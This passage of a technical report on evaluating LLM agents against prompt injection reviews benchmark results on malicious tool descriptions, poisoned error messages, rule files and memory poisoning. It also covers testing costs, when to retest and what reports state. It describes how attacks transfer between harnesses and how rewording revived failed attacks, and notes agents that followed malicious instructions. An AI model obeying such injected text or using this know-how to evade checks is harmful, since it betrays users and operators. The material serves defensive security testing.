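A third study, *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller loss. It put the attack in error messages from a service that the agent was testing. With GPT-5.4-mini, the ASR was 84.7% in Mini-SWE-Agent and 61.3% in Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 98.0% in Mini-SWE-Agent and 58.7% in Claude Code. Results varied widely between individual attacks. Two of the ten succeeded every time in all four configurations, while another, which changed file permissions, had an ASR of 100% in Mini-SWE-Agent and 0%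 in both Codex and Claude Code.

The three studies are too different to give a typical transfer rate between harnesses. The location of the attack may explain part of the difference in their results. A coding harness normally loads a rule file as instructions, and an agent has to read error messages to fix a fault, so attacks placed in either reach the model in any harness. Many of the attacks in INFUSE were in ordinary files and command output, which an agent with different tools might never read.

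### When one product's prompt layout matters

The effect of changing the model can itself depend on the harness. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *QueryIPI*, simulated five coding assistants using their leaked system prompts and tool definitions. They optimised a malicious tool description for each assistant with Claude Sonnet 4 as the model, then replaced the model and kept the description. The ASRs were:

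| Simulated assistant | Claude Sonnet 4 (source) | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 85% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Cline | 95% | 95% | 14% | 23% |
| Cursor | 92% | 61% | 52% | 21% |
| Trae | 89% | 29% | 24% | 2% |
| Windsurf | 73% | 15% | 13% | 34% |

After a switch to GPT-5, the attack would appear not to transfer if tested only in Copilot, but to transfer perfectly if tested only in Cline.

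Xie and colleagues blame Copilot's prompt, which runs all the tool descriptions together in one unstructured line. They think the search produced a description that depended on how Claude read this line, and that other models read it differently. But the success rate of a handwritten attack that had not gone through the search also fell in Copilot, from 78% with Claude to 0–1% with the other models, so overfitting to Claude is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The other models may give less weight to any instruction in that layout. Repeating the test with each description on its own line would show whether the layout matters.

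Both attacks also succeeded less often on the real products than in the simulations. When Xie and colleagues tried the optimised descriptions on the actual assistants, the average attack success rate fell from 87% to 50%. The handwritten attack's rate fell from 50% to 2%, so a tester who used only that attack would have thought the real assistants almost immune.

### What a replayed attack shows about the target

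A successful replay proves that the target is vulnerable to that attack, but the share of replays that succeed does not estimate the target's ordinary attack success rate (ASR), because the tester chose attacks that had already worked on another agent.

A failed replay is harder to interpret, because the target may have reacted to the attack's wording rather than to the harmful action. Fu and colleagues took three attacks that had almost stopped working in Codex and Claude Code and replaced their explicit commands with more neutral diagnostic language, keeping the goal and the rest of the test the same. The attack success rates rose from 0–13% to 33–73% in Codex, and from 0% to 40% for all three attacks in Claude Code.

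Some attacks fail by accident. Wang and colleagues examined 87 runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which the NumPy attack succeeded 27 times and failed 60 times. In 33 of the failures, the agent followed the malicious instruction but went back to the real package when the attacker's version failed to load. The agent became suspicious and refused in 16 others, and ignored the instruction without comment in 11. If the malicious package had loaded at once, the attack might also have succeeded in those 33 runs, raising its success rate from 31% to 69%.

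An attack can also fail by chance. One that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row. A tester can allow for this by replaying each attack several times on both the source and target agents. If the attack now fails on both, the result is not evidence that the target is safer.

Even many failed replays don't show how the target would do against attacks adapted to it. The optimised strings from Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5. But when the same researchers used another method to search for readable attacks directly against GPT-5, they succeeded on 30% of the task combinations at least once in four tries.

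## Deciding what to test and when to test again

Few teams can test every architecture with every model and attack, and published results leave large gaps. Hossain and colleagues found that 66% of the papers they reviewed study attacks on an agent's inputs, such as prompt injection, while only 4.7% study attacks on its actions, such as tool misuse and sandbox escapes. A team whose agent runs code or moves money therefore needs to do its own testing and choose which tests are worth running.

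### The price of a full grid

Suppose the furniture retailer is considering four builds of its support agent: a ReAct loop, an enforced plan, a ReAct loop with long-term memory, and an orchestrator with specialists. It has three candidate models and worries about five types of attack: direct misuse, injection through reviews, malicious tool descriptions, memory poisoning, and attacks through messages between agents. Memory poisoning applies only to the build with memory, and message attacks apply only to the orchestrator build. That leaves 14 of the 20 pairings of build and attack type, or 42 combinations to test across the three models.

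Distinguishing an ASR of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 attacks per pairing. If the attacker gets up to five attempts at each attack, that becomes up to 1,000 runs per pairing. With 42 pairings, plus 200 runs of benign tasks for each of the 12 configurations, the full grid takes up to 42 × 1,000 + 12 × 200 = 44,400 runs.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $40 per million output tokens. A run of 12 model calls, each with 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, costs 12 × ($0.08 + $0.02) = $1.20. At that rate, the full grid would cost up to $53,280, excluding the attacker's model, the judge and labor. Cheaper models would lower the total, while two-session memory tests and teams of agents would raise it.

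### Testing the model on its own

Much of this cost comes from running whole agents. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) tests single model calls instead. A language model keeps no state between calls, so everything that can influence its next output is in the context the harness sends. A tester can freeze one moment of an agent's run, insert an attack into the context and score the output from 0 to 1. The paper calls this a threat snapshot. In one example, a coding assistant has a poisoned rule file in its context, and the score depends on whether the model adds the attacker's software package or plans to.

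The b3 benchmark covers ten simulated applications at three levels of protection: a basic system prompt, a stronger prompt, and the basic prompt plus a check by the same model acting as judge. Each application at one protection level is called a snapshot. The attacks come from a game in which 947 players submitted 194,331 different attacks. The team replayed the successful ones on the game's seven models and kept 210 that worked best. Each of the 30 snapshots faces the 21 attacks for its application five times, which makes 30 × 21 × 5 = 3,150 calls per model. The model's vulnerability score is the mean of all 3,150 scores, which is not an attack success rate (ASR) because an output can earn part of a point.

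At the prices above, 3,150 calls cost $315, compared with $3,780 for the same number of complete runs. The tester also needs no working tools or simulated websites, and can use the result when considering any of the four builds.

Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models, all now old. Turning on reasoning made most models safer, but not the smallest ones. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family when reasoning was off. More capable models tended to be safer, but the two most capable ranked eighth and fourteenth for security, so a capability score is a poor substitute for a security test. The ranking also changed with the type of task under attack, so a tester should favour snapshots that resemble the agent's real work.

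The published confidence intervals reflect the randomness of the model's outputs but not the choice of attacks, because the team calculated them by resampling the five repeats of each attack. An interval for how the model would do against new attacks would be wider. The team found that the ranking stayed stable when they selected the attacks differently, although the quality of the attacks mattered most.

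The public version of b3 is also a weaker test, because the team withheld the best attacks to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training on them. Attacks in the public set score 0.18 on average, compared with 0.56 for the 210 in the benchmark. Scores from the public set are therefore not comparable with those in the published ranking.

### What a model-only test misses

A snapshot can show whether a model obeys a malicious instruction, calls a tool it shouldn't, or reveals its system prompt. Bazinska and colleagues argue that a model that is weak in a single step will also be weak over several. That makes a bad score a useful warning, and more conclusive than a good one, although the harness may still block the action the model chooses.

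When testing stored state, the tester puts the poisoned record into the context by hand, which skips the steps where the agent stores and retrieves it. Graphiti and Mem0 differed greatly on both steps in MemoryDojo. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for documents, since testers cannot use a snapshot to estimate how often a search would return the poisoned one.

Permissions are separate from the model. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, turning on auto-approve more than tripled the attack success rate, even though the model stayed the same. A snapshot test would have given one score for both settings.

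Divided tasks are even harder to test, because each call can look harmless. A specialist told only to click "Send" has no reason to refuse. Bazinska and colleagues suggest splitting such an attack into a chain of snapshots, one for each step the attacker needs. But the tester then has to know what the orchestrator would write to the specialist, which requires running the orchestrator.

b3 also leaves out success at honest tasks, so a model that refuses everything would get an excellent score.

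### Spending runs where the agent is exposed

The retailer can combine cheap tests of everything with expensive tests of a few routes:

| Step | Amount of testing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Map the trust boundaries | 14 of 20 pairings apply | No model calls |
| Test three models on snapshots | 3 × 3,150 calls | $945 |
| Screen all four builds with two models | 28 pairings × 30 attacks, and 8 configurations × 30 honest tasks | $1,296 |
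| Measure the exposed routes | 8 pairings × up to 1,000 runs, and 4 configurations × 200 honest runs | Up to $10,560 |
| Total | | Up to $12,801 |

This costs about a quarter as much as the full grid. The last step assumes that two builds are still being considered, each with two routes to measure, and that the retailer tests both with two models.

During mapping, the retailer can replace the model with a script that requests forbidden actions, such as a refund to a stranger's account. If the software blocks the request every time, no injected text can cause that action by the same route, and the retailer can reserve its test runs for routes where the outcome depends on the model's output.

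The snapshots should come from the retailer's own logs where possible. Wicaksono and colleagues found that some calls within an agent are far more vulnerable than others, so a general benchmark may miss the weakest one. This step can justify dropping a model that does much worse than the others. It cannot decide between models with similar results, because their order can change with the harness, as it did for GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 in HarnessRisk.

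Thirty attacks per pairing are enough to tell an ASR of 10% from one of about 40%, but a screen with no successes is weak evidence that a route is safe. A route with a true ASR of 10% would produce no successes in 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% of such screens, and one with a true ASR of 5% would do so in about 21%. The retailer should therefore measure any open route to payments or customer data, even if no attack succeeded in the screen. The 30 attacks should also include some written for the particular build.

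The final measurements need fresh runs. A pairing that did badly in the screen probably did so partly by chance, so adding the screening runs to the final count would exaggerate its ASR.

A team with only $2,500 could stop after the screen. It would learn which attack routes are easy to exploit and which builds fail at ordinary work, but it could not rank two builds with similar results.

### Changes that call for a new test

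Results go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and replaced it with Fable 5.2 on 9 November, about ten weeks later. Retesting everything after each change would cost too much, but most changes affect only part of the vulnerability profile:

| Change | What to test again | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model, or the fallback model behind it | Every attack type | A better average can hide a worse result on one type |
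| Harness version or system prompt | Every attack type, starting with indirect injection | The harness controls what the model reads and which actions need approval |
| New tool or MCP server | Indirect injection through its description and its results | New text enters the context, and existing attacks may gain a new way to do harm |
| Wider permissions | Every attack that could use the new permission | Attacks that used to fail at the last step may now succeed |
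| Memory or retrieval settings | Memory poisoning, over at least two sessions | Retrieving more records leaves more room for malicious ones |
| New agent role | Direct misuse and attacks through messages | The new agent may see only part of a harmful request, or hold a tool the others lack |

A model upgrade can change how safeguards work even if nobody has edited them. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists instructions written for earlier models, approvals and subagents among the areas where that model needs its own prompting. For example, an approval rule that worked with the old model may work differently with the new one.

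Prompts also change when the product is updated. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the prompts for versions 5.0 and 5.1 and found revised rules on lists and formatting. These rules don't obviously affect security, but other wording does. Agent-E stopped less of the direct misuse at the planning stage when its prompt lacked risk warnings. A team that rents its agent as a finished product may never hear of such an edit, so it should repeat a small test on a schedule as well as after announced changes.

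At $1.20 per run, 30 attacks on one route cost $36, which is cheap enough to run for every release. The team should test the old and new versions on the same attacks with the same judge, and keep those attacks private. It should also test newly written attacks separately, because a model can become resistant to familiar wording without becoming harder to attack with new wording.

### What a report has to state

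Baek and colleagues name inconsistent metrics and incomplete records of the agent's state during a run among the obstacles to comparing and reproducing results. A short report can avoid most of these problems. Here is an invented one for the retailer's enforced-plan build:

| Attack type | ASR after one attempt (95% interval) | ASR after up to five attempts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misuse | 6 of 200, 3.0% (1.4–6.4%) | 10 of 200, 5.0% (2.7–9.0%) |
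| Injection through reviews | 8 of 200, 4.0% (2.0–7.7%) | 22 of 200, 11.0% (7.4–16.1%) |
| Malicious tool description | Not tested | Not tested |
| Memory poisoning | Not definable | Not definable |
| Messages between agents | Not definable | Not definable |

The text around the table has to identify the model and any fallback, the harness version, the system prompt, the tools, the permissions and the memory settings. It should state that the denominator is all 200 attacks and how many of the failures were capability failures. It should describe the attacker's effort, including what the attacker knew about the build and whether they searched separately for attacks on each design. It should also give the success rate on honest tasks with the same settings, since an agent that completes 60% of its work is less useful than one that completes 95%.

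The intervals in the table are calculated as if the 200 attacks were unrelated. If many share a strategy, the report should give wider intervals and the number of strategies. Readers can check this if the report publishes the outcome of every run, as they could with the 130 outcomes Nguyen and Husain published.

### What system cards report

AI developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The most detailed results on prompt injection are broken down by product surface, the kind of product the model works in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, covers coding, tool use, controlling a computer through its screen, and web browsing. The contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show that Anthropic's card for version 5.2 keeps a section on prompt injection in agents.

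The September card includes a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1's overall ASR was 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. The 15-attempt rate was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use, so the overall figure understates the risk for a buyer who wants an agent to operate a desktop.

The model that looks safer under direct misuse can also change from one surface to another. In Claude Code, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests and Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6%. On malicious computer-use tasks, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% and Opus 5 refused 93.75%. The tasks also differed, so the surface may not explain the reversal.

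The card gives unusually full details of what was tested. Safety filters passed 23% of the Gray Swan runs, including about half of the coding runs, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that these fallbacks did not reduce robustness, because attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 fallback runs and four of 5,471 others. With only one success, though, the true attack success rate in fallback runs could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.3%. The tests also left out Anthropic's prompt-injection defences, which many of its products use, so those products may be safer than these figures suggest.

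Readers also need to know the benchmark version. In July, The Decoder reported an ASR of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model. Between the two reports, the reported test gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the newer figure also includes fallbacks. A buyer who compared Fable 5.1's 1.0% with the July figure would think its ASR was half that of Opus 5, but the like-for-like comparison puts it at about a fifth.

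Other developers have published less detail. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 separated results by surface, number of attempts and safeguards, while the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 did not. OpenAI's more recent safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol" and mentions tests in browsing and workplace settings. This mainly compares the two models, and a buyer would need the rate for each setting to use it.

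None of these breakdowns compares architectures. A surface such as coding combines a model with a particular harness and set of tools, so its ASR reflects a real configuration better than a score for the model alone does. But a buyer cannot use it to work out whether adding long-term memory or a second agent would raise the risk.

Public bodies and standards groups provide information about threats and help develop tests. Baek and colleagues describe OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, as sources for threat modelling, so both are most useful at the mapping stage. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan and model developers on the benchmark in Anthropic's card. That benchmark is also organized by product surface, with scenarios for coding, tool use and computer use.
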